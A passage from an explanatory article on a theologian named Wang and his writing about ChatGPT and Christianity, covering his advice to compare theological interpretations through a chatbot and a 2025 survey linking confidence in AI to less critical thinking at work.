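Wang advised asking an ordinary chatbot for several interpretations of a passage, for instance from fundamentalist, charismatic, evangelical and liberal theologians, with the strengths and weaknesses of each. He said believers could also use it to learn about the needs of people unlike themselves, such as sexual minorities or patients with terminal cancer. He recommended the same approach for the humanities in 2023. It works best for someone who then reads the theologians, because a chatbot's account of any of these schools of thought can be fluent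 but wrong.

The article cites two earlier pieces by Wang on ChatGPT and Christianity. He titled one 「道可道，非神道？」, adapting the opening of the *Daodejing*, the Daoist classic, to ask whether a way that can be put into words is not God's way. In the subtitle, he calls ChatGPT eloquent and mentions its challenge to the church. The post numbers on his blog suggest that this piece appeared before the "post-knowledge" essay, so he may have been writing early on about the difference between speaking well and speaking truly.

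Some evidence supports his prediction that relying on AI weakens critical thinking. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically about the task, while those with more confidence in themselves reported thinking more critically. The survey relied on people's own accounts and can't show that AI caused the difference. It also concerned office work, and believers may behave differently when they ask AI about their faith.
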